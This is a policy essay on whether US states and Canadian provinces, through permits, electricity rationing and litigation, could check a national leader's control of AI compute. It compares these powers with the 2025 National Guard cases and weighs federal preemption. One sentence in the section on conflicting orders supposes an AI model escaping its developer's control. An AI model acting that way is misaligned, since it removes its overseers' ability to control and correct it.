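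Trump used this law to send Guard members to three cities over the objections of their states' governors. On June 7, 2025, he called up California Guard members after protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids. He called up Oregon Guard members for Portland on September 28 and 300 Illinois Guard members for Chicago on October 4. The next day he also federalized Texas Guard members and sent them to Chicago. California, Oregon and Illinois all sued.

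| | Los Angeles | Portland | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from call-up to first court order against it | 5 days | 6 days | 5 days |
| First appeals ruling | For Trump, within 2 weeks | For Trump, after about 3 weeks; the full court set it aside 8 days later | For Illinois on deployment, within 2 weeks |
| Next major ruling | Trial judge ordered an end to the deployment after almost 27 weeks | Trial judge permanently barred the deployment after almost 6 weeks | Supreme Court ruled for Illinois after more than 11 weeks |

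Trial judges in all three cities acted within a week, but the results on appeal were very different. In Los Angeles, the Ninth Circuit suspended the trial judge's order the same day, so federalized troops stayed in the city for months while California kept litigating. In Chicago, the appeals court let Trump keep the Illinois troops under his control instead of the governor's but didn't let him deploy them, so Illinois kept them off the city's streets during the case.

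The Trump administration then applied to the Supreme Court on October 17, and Illinois responded three days later, according to the docket for *No. 25A443* (2025). The government wanted "immediate" relief, Law Dork reports, but waited more than two months for a ruling. Deployment had been blocked since October 9, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025), and it stayed blocked when the justices ruled 6–3 for Illinois on December 23.

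The Supreme Court's order in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) depends on the meaning of "regular forces". The government said the phrase meant civilian officers such as immigration agents, but the majority decided that it probably meant the regular military. On that reading, the president must be unable to execute the laws even with the Army, so he probably also needs legal authority to use the Army for that purpose. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 usually forbids that use, and the government had not identified any exception that applied in Illinois.

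Illinois won with an argument that it had earlier declined to make. Marty Lederman, a law professor, raised it in an outside brief, and the Court then asked both sides to address it. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the state had given up the argument in the lower courts. A governor who resists a president is unlikely to get this kind of help often.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result on narrower grounds. He imagined a mob about to storm a federal courthouse in Philadelphia, with local police outnumbered and the Army too far away. Under the majority's reading, he wrote, the president presumably could not use this law to call up the Guard. He also worried that presidents might respond to that reading by using regular troops more often.

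The ruling was preliminary, and the justices did not say that governors have a veto. But its effect in Illinois was close to one. NPR's *Supreme Court rules against Trump in National Guard case* reports that Trump could not send in the Guard for the time being without the governor's permission. A president can still find governors who will agree. Tennessee's governor agreed to a deployment in Memphis, where opponents had to sue under state law.

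On December 31, Trump announced he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, and said troops might return. In January 2026 he threatened to invoke the Insurrection Act in Minnesota, where protesters were confronting immigration officers. That act allows a president to use the Guard and regular troops against a governor's wishes in some circumstances. Kavanaugh read the Supreme Court's December order as not addressing the act.

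### Where the comparison with compute fails

A governor commands the National Guard until the president calls it into federal service, but has no such authority over data centers, which companies own. A company may let the president use its data center even if the governor objects. However, no law lets the president call chips into federal service as he can the Guard. The nearest equivalent is a priority order under the Defense Production Act, which a company could contest in court.

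Soldiers can also refuse orders. Guard members swear to support both the nation and their state, and a commander who thinks an order is illegal can decline to carry it out. Forethought worries that AI could replace the people who might refuse. A court order against a deployment adds to the soldiers' own judgment, whereas a state's objection to an AI workload might be the only objection.

A state would also find it harder to get into court in time. Illinois knew on the first day that Trump had called up its troops, and journalists could film what the troops did. A governor might never learn that a data center had started running a surveillance system for the president. Without that evidence, judges might take longer to stop a misuse of compute than the five or six days they took to stop the Guard deployments.

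Court orders don't work as well for software as they do for troops. A judge can stop soldiers from patrolling by ordering them home. But an order telling a company to stop training a model for the president would come too late if federal officials already had a copy of the finished model.

Reactors and waste sites are poor analogies for data centers in other ways too. A reactor takes many years to build, so a utility can lose interest in the project before a moratorium ends, while companies can build a large AI site in about two years. Congress allowed the Energy Department to consider only Yucca Mountain for a repository, which gave Nevada leverage that none of the dozens of places with large AI data centers has on its own.

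## Canadian provinces that ration electricity for data centers

Canadian provinces have more constitutional power over electricity than American states, which share its regulation with FERC. Quebec and British Columbia also own the companies that supply most of their power. In October 2026 a Senate committee asked Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, about data centers' electricity use. "The federal government is not responsible for power," he replied, according to Global News' *Ottawa ‘not responsible’ for regulating AI data centre power use*. If a subnational government can use the grid to check national control of AI compute, a Canadian province has the best chance of doing so.

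### Why provinces control the power

Some of this power comes from ownership. Section 109 of the Constitution Act, 1867 left public lands and minerals with the founding provinces, and Alberta gained control of its own lands and minerals in 1930. The provinces therefore own much of the gas in the ground and control the rivers that feed the big dams.

Section 92A, which Canada added to the same act in 1982, gives each province exclusive power to make laws on the "development, conservation and management" of its generating sites and facilities. It does not mention delivering electricity to customers, so provinces rely on their older powers in Section 92 over local works and over property and civil rights for that. The federal government regulates nuclear plants, power exports to the United States and lines that cross provincial borders.

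A valid federal law overrides a conflicting provincial one, much as under American preemption. But Canadian courts don't infer that Parliament has excluded provincial law from a whole field just because it has legislated heavily there.

### Three ways to ration electricity

Quebec decides which large projects get electricity case by case. Since 2023, anyone who wants 5 megawatts or more has needed authorization from a provincial minister, and blockchain projects need it from 50 kilowatts, according to the law firm BLG (2026). The minister considers the grid's capacity and the project's economic, social and environmental effects. A draft regulation would add up the electricity that goes to particular users, sites and types of activity (RRI Canada's *Tightening Oversight of Power Distribution* (2026)), which should make it harder to avoid review by splitting up a project.

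The government announced its first decisions in August 2023. The winners include a battery-materials venture involving Ford and a factory for the bathroom company Duravit, according to a ministry list reproduced in a filing at Quebec's energy regulator, the Régie de l’énergie (2024). Data centers in Quebec have to compete with projects like these for electricity. Hydro-Québec, the provincial utility, says the selection process ensures that Quebec's energy "is used where it has the most impact". It has also proposed charging large new data centers an average of 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, about double what its current large customers pay. The Régie scheduled a hearing on the proposed rate for early October, according to Mondaq's *Three Power Shifts Shaping Canada’s Data Centre Market* (2026).

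British Columbia sets aside a fixed amount of power and makes data centers bid for it. The Government of British Columbia's *Data Centre Facility and Hydrogen Production Facility Power Supply Regulation* (2026) lets the provincial utility, BC Hydro, offer at most 300 megawatts of new capacity to AI data centers and 100 to conventional ones over the two years from February 1, 2026. AI projects can also have whatever the conventional ones leave unused. In the third year the limits are 150 and 50 megawatts. The bidding process covers requests for at least 10 megawatts, and no single request may exceed 145.

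BC Hydro (2026) requires each bidder to have sound finances, pay at least 10% above the standard rate, and agree to cut at least 10% of its load on a day's notice without compensation. It then scores the qualifying bids out of 100: 30 points for cost and benefit to the utility, 30 for data sovereignty, 20 for local economic benefits, 10 for environmental effects, and 10 for benefits to First Nations. Losing projects can't enter the connection queue, and those already in it must leave.

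Winning bidders still aren't guaranteed electricity. Winning only lets a project continue through the connection process, according to BC Hydro's *Questions and answers for 2026 Call for Demand* (2026). BC Hydro planned to notify bidders in mid-September 2026 but does not appear to have published the results by late November. It expects to hold the next call in early 2028.

Alberta has mostly private power companies and rations connections for a different reason, grid reliability. Its grid operator, the Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO), decided that it could reliably connect only 1,200 megawatts of large data centers by 2028, according to Bennett Jones' *Large Load Integration on Alberta Electricity Grid*. AESO has allocated all of that capacity to two projects, of 970 and 230 megawatts. A June 2026 regulation requires AESO to give priority to data centers that come with dedicated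 new generation or storage.

| | Quebec | British Columbia | Alberta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | A provincial minister | BC Hydro, under cabinet rules | AESO, under provincial rules |
| Smallest project covered | 5 MW; 50 kW for blockchain | 10 MW | Large loads |
| Amount available | Case by case | 400 MW for data centers over two years, including 300 MW reserved for AI | 1,200 MW for 2027 and 2028 |
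| Main test | Benefit to Quebec and capacity of the grid | Scored bids, with 30% for data sovereignty | Reliability; since June 2026, priority for new generation or storage |
| Known result | First authorizations in August 2023 | No published winners found | All 1,200 MW allocated to two projects |

Politicians have less direct control over Alberta's grid than over Quebec's. The Government of Alberta's *Is Alberta's grid ready?* says the reliability decisions of AESO, the province's grid operator, "are not directed by government". A premier who wanted to block a particular data center would probably have to change the law or the regulation first, whereas Texas Governor Greg Abbott gave ERCOT, his state's main grid operator, a directive.

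Developers that build their own power plants are still subject to provincial control. In August 2026 the Alberta Utilities Commission, an independent regulator, rejected a 1.4-gigawatt plant for a proposed data center near the town of Olds. It found too little justification for putting the plant about 800 metres from roughly 700 homes, according to Western Standard's *Capital Power CEO says Alberta’s AI strategy is drawing interest*. In November the province proposed a 600-metre buffer between data centers and homes, with exceptions for some projects already underway (Friesen 2026, *Alberta proposes new limits on where data centres can go*). The Olds plant would have been farther from homes than that, so the buffer alone would not have stopped it.

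Other provinces are also moving towards choosing which data centers they accept. Ontario has consulted on requiring government approval before a large data center connects to the grid. New Brunswick plans a five-point test for proposed data centers, including those already under review, and legislation to give the province more control over electricity deals (Kervin, 2026, *New Brunswick to put proposed data centres through five-point test*).

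### Choosing by owner and by computation

British Columbia considers foreign control when it allocates electricity to data centers, something American permit law rarely allows. Under the province's regulation, BC Hydro must consider where a data center's operator was incorporated and "the manner in which data is to be safeguarded against disclosure outside of Canada". BC Hydro's scoring rules add the "degree of foreign control and access" and the share of the facility set aside for digital sovereignty. A bidder that scored zero on these would lose almost a third of the available points. It could still win if few others applied, because BC Hydro may accept every qualified AI bid if their total is within the limit.

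The province also classifies data centers by what they compute. A site counts as an AI data center if at least 10% of its electricity goes to AI tasks and supporting equipment. The Government of British Columbia's *Cryptocurrency Power Regulation* (2024) bars BC Hydro from supplying new cryptocurrency projects. In *Conifex Timber v. British Columbia* (2024), a trial judge upheld an earlier, temporary refusal to supply them, accepting that the provincial cabinet could treat cryptocurrency miners differently from other customers.

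These categories are still too broad to control a particular use of the chips. BC Hydro can distinguish AI from bitcoin mining, but it doesn't score projects on whether an AI model will plan hospital staffing or track protesters. Data sovereignty is also the wrong test for restraining a prime minister, because it favours Canadian owners and keeps data away from foreign governments. A data center run by a Canadian company for the federal government should score very well.

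British Columbia's cabinet could change the criteria by amending its regulation without a vote in the legislature, as long as it stayed within the powers the legislature had given it. In its bidding rules, BC Hydro also reserves the right to exercise its discretion "with no requirement to act reasonably or provide reasons". A court might not always accept that from a public body, but American permitting agencies normally can't make such a claim at all.

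Once a data center is running, the province has less control under these rules. BC Hydro can ask a winning bidder to cut its power use by no more than it promised. At the 10% minimum, a 145-megawatt site would lose 14.5 megawatts for perhaps four hours at a time, so the operator could keep most of its chips running. In the campaign for October's provincial election, the BC Greens promised to go further by halting both the construction and operation of AI data centers until the province had completed an audit and introduced new regulation, according to The Canadian Press' *BC Greens say public must have a say whether AI data centres* (2026).

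Canada's constitution does not protect private property or contracts the way the American one does, so a provincial legislature could probably order its own utility to cut off a customer's power completely, and deny compensation if the law said so clearly. No province has such a law for data centers.

The law could be vulnerable because of its purpose, since Canadian courts look at what a law is really about when they decide whether a province had the power to pass it. In 1980, Newfoundland's legislature passed an act to take back the water rights for the Churchill Falls dam, trying to escape a 1969 contract that sent most of the dam's power to Hydro-Québec at low prices. A province normally controls its own rivers, but the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the act in 1984 because its real aim was to cancel Hydro-Québec's rights, which lay outside Newfoundland.

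If a province passed a law cutting off a data center to stop the prime minister from using it, Ottawa would argue that the law was really about defence or federal policing. Canadian courts also protect the core of a federal power from provincial laws that impair it. Like an American state, the province would be legally safer refusing power to all large AI sites because of cost or scarcity.

### What Ottawa could do in reply

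The most powerful federal response is the declaratory power in Section 92(10)(c) of the Constitution Act, 1867. Parliament can take jurisdiction over a work inside one province, without the province's consent, by declaring it to be "for the general Advantage of Canada". Parliament has used this power hundreds of times, mostly for railways, but very rarely in recent decades.

Section 92A left Parliament's declaratory power in place. Ontario's public utility owned nuclear plants that Parliament had declared to be for Canada's general advantage, and in *Ontario Hydro v. Ontario* (1993) the Supreme Court of Canada ruled 4–3 that federal law governed labour relations there. Parliament could make a similar declaration about a data center. It might also have to make one about the power line or the dam, because federal jurisdiction over the data center would not require a provincial utility to supply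 it with electricity.

A declaration needs an act of Parliament, but this requirement constrains a prime minister less than needing an act of Congress constrains a president. A prime minister usually leads the largest party in the House of Commons, and one with a majority can often pass a bill quickly. A declaration would be harder politically than legally, particularly in Quebec, where Hydro-Québec is a symbol of the province's autonomy.

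The Emergencies Act of 1988 lets Canada's federal government declare an emergency before Parliament votes. The declaration takes effect at once, and the government must ask Parliament within seven sitting days to confirm it. The act covers only a temporary crisis that seriously endangers Canadians or threatens the country's security, and that no other federal law can deal with. Disconnecting a data center would not normally meet this test.

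The Emergencies Act also gives provinces a limited veto. If the effects of a public welfare or public order emergency are confined to one province, the federal cabinet can declare it only after that province says the emergency is beyond its capacity or authority. The cabinet doesn't need such a statement to declare an international emergency, which involves foreign coercion or force, and it can then regulate an industry and the use of its equipment, which could include data centers. Courts may be slow to correct misuse of the act. Justin Trudeau's government used it for nine days in February 2022 against protests by truckers and others, and a federal judge didn't rule that use unreasonable until January 2024.

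In theory, the federal cabinet can also disallow a provincial act within a year of receiving it. It has not done so since 1943, and an attempt today would cause a constitutional crisis.

Money is a more likely form of pressure. The federal and provincial governments have together committed $3.9 billion to a new transmission line in northern British Columbia (Western Standard's *Ottawa, BC launch major power line for LNG, mining projects*). Ottawa could refuse to fund its share of the next project unless the province supplies power to a national AI site, or it could spend the money in a more willing province. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 1991 that Parliament may reduce payments to provinces without their consent, so a province can't count on continued federal money. But withholding money from a future power line would take years to have much effect.

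Canada's federal government has so far relied on persuasion. The data center principles it published on September 3, 2026 are voluntary and do not replace provincial approvals, according to Mondaq's *Powering Up*. BetaKit's *Here’s how every Canadian province and territory is governing data centres* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the 23 signatories.

### How much frontier compute is in Canada?

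The provinces have strong powers over a small amount of frontier compute. Canada has only a handful of very large data centers, and there seems to be no public evidence that a leading frontier model has been trained there. Nobody appears to publish a total for the country's frontier training compute. Planned projects are much bigger and could raise data center capacity to 20 GW, according to a government document cited in The Canadian Press' *Data centre capacity could soar to 20 GW in planned projects* (2026). As in Texas, though, many proposed data centers may never be built.

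The largest announced projects are mostly outside Quebec and British Columbia, the provinces with the most developed selection rules:

- Anthropic has signed a 20-year lease in Nova Scotia. The site should start with 95 megawatts in late 2027 and reach 420 with an expansion planned for mid-2028.
- Meta plans a $13 billion campus in Alberta, with its own gas plant due in 2030.
- The telecom company BCE plans to expand a site in Saskatchewan to 1.2 gigawatts, according to Western Standard's *Telus pulls out of two Vancouver AI data centre projects*.

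Anthropic's finished site would use more power than British Columbia is offering to all new data centers over two years. The province's 145-megawatt limit on each request rules out gigawatt campuses like those in Texas and Tennessee. Another telecom company, Telus, had planned to acquire more than 60,000 advanced Nvidia chips for its data centers in British Columbia before it left two of the three projects in November. Even if each chip matched four H100s, together they would have had about a sixth of Colossus 2's computing power.

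A prime minister who wanted the most capable AI would therefore probably rent it from an American company, on chips in the United States, where no province could cut off the electricity. Provinces would have more influence if the federal government insisted on keeping its most sensitive work in Canada, because that work would need a Canadian site and a province willing to power it.

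## Do state powers guard against a power grab or fragment AI policy?

American states and Canadian provinces can hinder a national government that wants more computing power. Some people want American states to keep these powers as protection against a president who misuses AI. Others want the federal government to take charge because they expect fifty sets of rules to slow American developers while rivals abroad catch up.

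### The case for states

James Madison made the classic argument for states as a safeguard against abuse of power in *Federalist 51*, a 1788 essay supporting the proposed Constitution. He argued that a single republic can guard against abuse only by dividing its one government into departments. The Constitution divides power first between the nation and the states, then among the branches of each. Madison called this a "double security" for the people's rights, because the two governments would control each other while each also controlled itself. The States Forum's *Firebreak Federalism* applies the idea to periods when federal power is politically consolidated and Congress may have little wish to restrain a president.

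The law professor Ernest Young (2025), in *States in the Separation of Powers*, observes that Madison gave few specifics about how the division of power between nation and states relates to the division among branches. That relationship matters here because the president is only one part of the national government. A state resists the country's elected legislature when it obstructs an act of Congress, but it may be defending that legislature when it obstructs a president who has ignored the act.

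Jessica Bulman-Pozen (2012), in *Federalism as a safeguard of the separation of powers*, builds on this distinction. Congress often invites the states to carry out its statutes. If state officials disagree with the president about what a statute requires, they can claim to be following Congress, and the president then has to defend his own reading. The states can also ask Congress or the courts for support. *Uncooperative Federalism*, an earlier paper by Bulman-Pozen and Gerken, described how states that carry out federal policy can dissent from within.

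This theory does not give states a general right to resist a president, because it covers only authority that comes from Congress. Of a host state's powers, air permitting fits the theory best, since state agencies issue many air permits under the federal Clean Air Act. If a president told Ohio to overlook a favored data center's emissions, Ohio could answer that Congress had required the limits. Ohio could not make that argument for its zoning rules, nor could California for SB 53, its frontier AI law.

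Bulman-Pozen's later article, *Partisan Federalism* (2014), explains that state officials check Washington largely because the two parties compete, and the party out of power nationally can fight from the states it controls. That party usually controls many states. Democrats held 16 governorships when Trump first took office in January 2017, which was unusually few. Republicans held 27 when Joe Biden took office in 2021, and Democrats held 23 when Trump returned in 2025. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will have 30.

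In *States are now the check on America's executive*, Bloomberg columnist Mary Ellen Klas (2025) credits state officials, sometimes from both parties, with slowing Trump in 2025 while Congress did little. Illinois, for example, kept the National Guard off Chicago's streets, although it needed the courts' help.

### The case for national authority

In *AI at a Crossroads*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Kevin Frazier (2025) argues that regulating frontier models belongs exclusively to the national government. He draws three principles from the founding of the United States. First, matters that affect the whole country's economic and political stability are national, even if Congress has not yet acted on them. Second, a state's authority ends at its border, however large its economy. Third, citizens should live under rules made by people they can vote out, and a Texan cannot vote out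 a California legislator.

Frazier's example of a national matter is AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. He also has to distinguish the Supreme Court's 2023 pork decision, which let California set welfare standards for pigs raised elsewhere. He argues that a farmer can meet California's standard without changing the product, whereas a state's rules for training would change the model itself. No developer can afford 50 training runs that each last for months, so everyone would get the version that satisfies one state. In an essay based on the testimony, *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, he calls training even two frontier models a billion-dollar undertaking.

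The argument works well against a law that dictates how a model behaves, but less well against SB 53, because a developer can publish one safety framework for the whole country without retraining its models. Frazier's first principle also goes further than current law. When Congress has not acted, states may generally regulate even nationally important issues, within constitutional limits.

His objection about consent applies more directly to California's proposed shutdown order than to an Ohio building permit. If California halted a model everywhere, people in the other 49 states would lose it because of officials they did not elect. Ohio would be regulating land inside its own border, although refusing a permit could still affect users elsewhere.

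Frazier proposes that Washington govern the development of frontier models and that states govern how people use them locally. He wants Congress to legislate on the national part, so his argument gives little support to a president who commands frontier compute without a statute. A federal statute that governed development and also limited the president's own use of AI would do what Frazier asks and address much of the case for state powers.

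In practice, the choice may be between state laws and very little regulation. New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* argues this in reply to Frazier and Adam Thierer, another supporter of preemption. Executive orders are a poor substitute for a statute because the next president can revoke them. Biden's order requiring developers to report their largest training runs lasted less than 15 months.

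Fear of foreign rivals gives the debate much of its urgency. Americans for Prosperity's coalition letter *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) told Congress in January that growing regulatory fragmentation threatened national security. The New York reply points out that China has far more national AI regulation than the United States and has still been catching up. This is decent evidence that a country can regulate AI and advance quickly. It is weaker evidence about fragmentation, because China's single set of national rules doesn't show what fifty different sets of state rules would do.

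### How an industry group reached $600 billion

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), it estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035.

The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper government contracts. CCIA expects the federal government to spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. It assumes that workers who use AI are 15% more productive and that preemption would raise AI adoption at these firms by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% gain in productivity, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion. CCIA gives no evidence for the 20%, and it assumes that competition would make contractors pass on the whole saving.

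The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts with *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon estimates that AI will make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035 than it would otherwise be. CCIA phases in this gain evenly over ten years, which adds about $3.2 trillion of output in total. It then counts 17.3% of that output as tax revenue, because that is the average share of GDP that the federal government collects.

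Arnon compares an economy with AI to one without it, but CCIA uses the same numbers to compare an economy with preemption to one without it. CCIA therefore credits preemption with everything AI adds to output, which would be right only if state laws otherwise prevented all of that growth during the decade. In its text, CCIA itself makes only the weaker claim that, without preemption, *most* of the domestic benefits would arrive after 2035.

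A simple correction is to multiply the $561 billion by the share of AI's gains that state laws would block. Preemption would bring in about $56 billion if those laws blocked 10% of the gains, and less than $6 billion if they blocked 1%. Arnon did not model state laws, so his forecast does not show what that share is, and CCIA does not estimate it.

The even phase-in also makes the revenue arrive earlier. CCIA puts AI's addition to GDP at 0.3% by 2027, while Arnon's productivity figures imply less than 0.2% by then. His very preliminary estimate is that AI as a whole would reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the decade. Deficits and tax receipts are different measures, but it is odd that one AI policy would raise more in taxes than all of AI would cut from deficits.

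CCIA had published a much lower estimate six months earlier in *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). The same economist, Trevor Wagener, wrote both.

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Assumed rise in adoption from preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Savings on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
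| Extra output over the decade | $1.2 trillion | About $3.2 trillion |
| Extra federal tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | Up to $269 billion | About $600 billion |

The total more than doubled mainly because Wagener changed how he estimated growth. In May he added the same $120 billion to output every year, and in November he used a gain that grew to $659 billion a year by 2035. He calls the second estimate conservative because it uses Penn Wharton's forecast, the lowest of the four he considered. But even with a cautious forecast, the estimate isn't conservative if it credits all of AI's gains to preemption.

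The Congressional Budget Office's February 2026 outlook already includes faster productivity growth from AI, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*. Repeating the calculation with these newer figures and adding Arnon's whole forecast would therefore count some of the gain twice.

The cost of a single state's law is no easier to establish. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado's 2024 AI Act would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. Colorado replaced the act before it took effect, so nobody can compare the projection with what happened.

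Most importantly for host states, CCIA's estimate covers laws that specifically target AI, not the effects of a state refusing a data center a permit or electricity.

### Conflicting safety duties

The number of state AI bills is weak evidence that state laws conflict, though lobbyists often cite it. CCIA counted 1,134 bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Noah Farnsworth puts the figures at 1,208 bills and 145 enacted, and cites a tracker that found 1,561 more bills in the first three months of 2026. By either count, about 12% of the 2025 bills became law. Many concerned consumer protection, hiring or deepfakes, and a rule about fake campaign videos does not contradict one about hiring software.

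State laws truly conflict only when one requires what another forbids, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois don't appear to do that. New York's final text follows California's closely but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, so a company that meets New York's deadline also meets California's. Illinois adds audits, which neither of the other states prohibits. Developers face more paperwork and more regulators, but they can comply with all three laws using one model.

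State laws could still conflict, though. One state could require chatbots to refuse questions about obtaining an abortion while another made that refusal illegal. A developer could block some answers by location without retraining the model, but users travel and can disguise where they are. Such conflicts would be more likely if states moved from requiring disclosure to controlling what models say.

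States can best answer the complaint about conflicting duties by deliberately copying one another. Congress has encouraged this before through the Clean Air Act, which lets California ask for permission to set its own vehicle emissions standards and lets other states adopt California's standards only if theirs are identical. A carmaker therefore faces at most two standards. A similar rule for AI would reduce conflicts more than floor preemption, which still allows fifty different additions to the federal minimum. Hung proposes another version, in which the federal government sets benchmarks and gives states incentives to pass model laws.

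California's position under the Clean Air Act is not secure, however. In June 2025, Trump signed three congressional resolutions that cancelled federal permission for some of the state's vehicle standards, and California sued. States that relied on a similar exception for AI would face the same risk.

### Uneven siting of data centers

Each data center only has to satisfy the rules where it stands, so differences in where states allow them don't create the same legal problem. But a frozen project might have to start again in a state with a longer wait for power, and the companies that buy computing time would pay part of the cost of that delay.

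Forecasts so far suggest that this harm would be modest. Rystad Energy estimates that a pause in Texas until September 2027 would delay only about 2.5% of the capacity developers will build nationally from 2027 to 2030. A longer freeze, or one that several large states joined, could do far more harm. This risk is the best evidence for the national security objection, since frontier developers need a few very large sites and cannot easily replace them with many small ones.

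Data centers in Virginia also increase demand across PJM's regional grid, which can raise electricity costs for households in states that refused to host any. Regional rules that charge new data centers for the supply they need would address this better than a local ban or federal control of zoning.

Uneven siting could also weaken states as a check on a president, because developers will tend to build where officials are most welcoming, and those officials may be the least willing to say no later. A state that refuses every data center keeps its land and water but gives up its power over running machines. Vermont, for example, has no say over a site in Columbus, while Ohio can set rules for disconnecting it.

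Even the White House's framework would let states use zoning to decide where data centers go. So there is less disagreement about siting than complaints about a patchwork of state laws suggest, at least while states act for local reasons.

### Two governments giving orders at once

Suppose a governor orders a data center to stop work on a surveillance system, and an hour later the Defense Department sends the operator a priority order for the same system. A valid federal order would probably prevail if the two conflicted. But the operator could not be sure the federal order was valid, and its lawyers might have only an afternoon to decide.

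Unelected company managers would then choose which government to obey. They would probably choose the federal government, because willfully refusing a valid priority order is a federal crime, while many state rules carry only civil penalties. Uncertainty would therefore tend to favor the president, even when the governor was right.

The National Guard deployments of 2025 are the closest real test of a conflict between state and federal control. Soldiers knew to follow federal orders once the president had called them up, and judges decided afterwards whether he had the authority to do so. Data center operators have no settled rule for whose orders to follow when state and federal governments disagree.

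Excluding states from AI policy would not end all the confusion, since two federal courts reached different results on Anthropic's blacklisting without any state's involvement. But states add to the number of parties giving AI companies instructions, as when California and Florida asked courts to impose different restrictions on OpenAI.

A state's refusal could also make a crisis worse. Huq and Clopton (2026), in *Agonistic Federalism*, describe a style of conflict in which each side pushes past old legal limits to win the power to decide, as well as the policy dispute itself. They think the Trump administration adopted this style in 2025. States did not respond in kind at first, but Huq and Clopton warn of a vicious circle if they do.

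In one of their examples, after a dispute over two transgender athletes in Maine, the Agriculture Department froze money that helped the state feed low-income children. A federal judge ordered the money released. Stateline's *States will shape America’s future as nation confronts a pivotal choice* likewise describes federal money as leverage that Trump uses against state leaders he considers enemies. A governor who shut down a data center might have to defend programs unrelated to AI.

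A federal lead on catastrophic risk makes sense when a model has escaped its developer's control, because a single agency could coordinate the shutdown across several states. But if the president is misusing the model, conflicting orders are unavoidable, because someone must be able to contradict the president in order to check him.

### When the state is the danger

States' rights have a bad history. Hardy and Shorman note in *Dems, Republicans look to states’ rights as way out of political woes* that the idea evokes memories of slavery and segregation, even as Democrats take it up against Trump. In September 1957, the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent Army paratroopers to get the students inside. If the governor had been able to veto the use of federal force,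 he could have kept them out for longer. Similarly, a governor who could veto federal uses of AI could block the Justice Department from using it to find racial discrimination in voting.

More recently, the political scientist Jacob Grumbach measured how well states protect democracy. His *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding* (2022) combines 51 indicators into a State Democracy Index covering 2000 to 2018. The indicators include how fairly states draw electoral districts, how easily people can register and vote, and how long they wait at polling places. Wisconsin and North Carolina were among the states whose scores fell sharply after Republicans took control of their governments.

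Grumbach then compared score changes in states where party control changed with those in other states, which filters out lasting differences between states and trends common to all of them. He found that Republican control of a state's government substantially reduced its score, while close party competition, polarization and demographic change within the state had little effect. He suggests that the interests of the groups in each national party matter more than conditions inside a state.

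From 2011 to 2018, Republicans controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers in all five states that now host the largest AI data centers. Grumbach's finding is therefore directly relevant to the states with the most useful powers over frontier compute.

His index has limits as evidence about a veto. Its scores depend on which practices count as democratic, and someone who thinks strict voter identification protects elections would rate some states higher. It also stops in 2018, so it misses later changes such as California's in November 2025, when voters replaced congressional maps drawn by an independent commission with maps that favored Democrats, in response to a Republican redistricting in Texas. The index covers how a state runs its elections and doesn't measure whether its officials would resist an illegal federal order.

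Still, backsliding could weaken some keyholders more than others. A party can draw districts that keep it in control of a state legislature after most voters have turned against it. The whole state elects the governor, so giving the governor the decision avoids this problem, but it also makes the decision depend more on one politician's loyalty to his party.

Party loyalty is a serious weakness in Madison's plan. The law professor Jim Gardner argues, in a draft whose abstract appeared on Election Law Blog, that national parties gave states a way to influence Washington but also eroded their political independence. States may have the power to resist but no position of their own to defend. In 2025, the five states with the largest data centers all had Republican governors. One of them, Texas, let Trump send its Guard members to Chicago. Under Bulman-Pozen's account of party competition, governors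 like these would offer little resistance.

State officials sometimes refuse a president of their own party. In January 2021, Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, rejected Trump's request to "find" enough votes to reverse his defeat there. In December 2025, Indiana's Republican-controlled Senate voted 31–19 against the new congressional map that Trump wanted. Hardy reports in *Governors, lawmakers place more focus on states’ rights* that governors and legislators from both parties think Washington has become too powerful and want states to keep control of energy, among other subjects. A refusal by an ally is therefore plausible, but too uncertain to rely on.

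Elections can quickly change how well states check the president. From January 2027, Democrats will govern at least Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The check is therefore much stronger after a midterm that went badly for the president than it was in his first year, and a president who wanted to seize power could time the attempt for when the check is weak. The same governors would be much less of an obstacle to a Democratic president.

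Even an opposition governor might hesitate to close data centers for fear of losing tax revenue. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that data centers supplied as much as 31% of revenue in one of the localities they studied. School boards and developers would object if a state official threatened to close the sites. California's budget similarly depends on its frontier AI companies. This dependence could grow as new campuses add taxes that local governments come to rely on.

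Voters can press officials to restrict data centers, as the local moratoriums of 2026 showed. But a governor who closed a profitable data center to restrain the president would need voters to care about something they could not see from their homes.

A governor might also use the power to refuse electricity for his own benefit. He could threaten to deny a developer electricity unless the company gave state police a model without the usual restrictions, or took down a chatbot that criticized him. Forethought's warning about leaders who no longer need other people's cooperation applies to governors as well as national leaders. Control over electricity doesn't let a governor operate the chips, but he could still trade his consent for favors.

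Courts offer some protection against this, particularly if the governor punishes a company for its speech. The spread of data centers across states offers more protection. A developer that Texas tried to extort could move some of its work to Ohio or Virginia, so no single governor could dictate terms to the whole industry.

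## What a working state veto over AI compute would require

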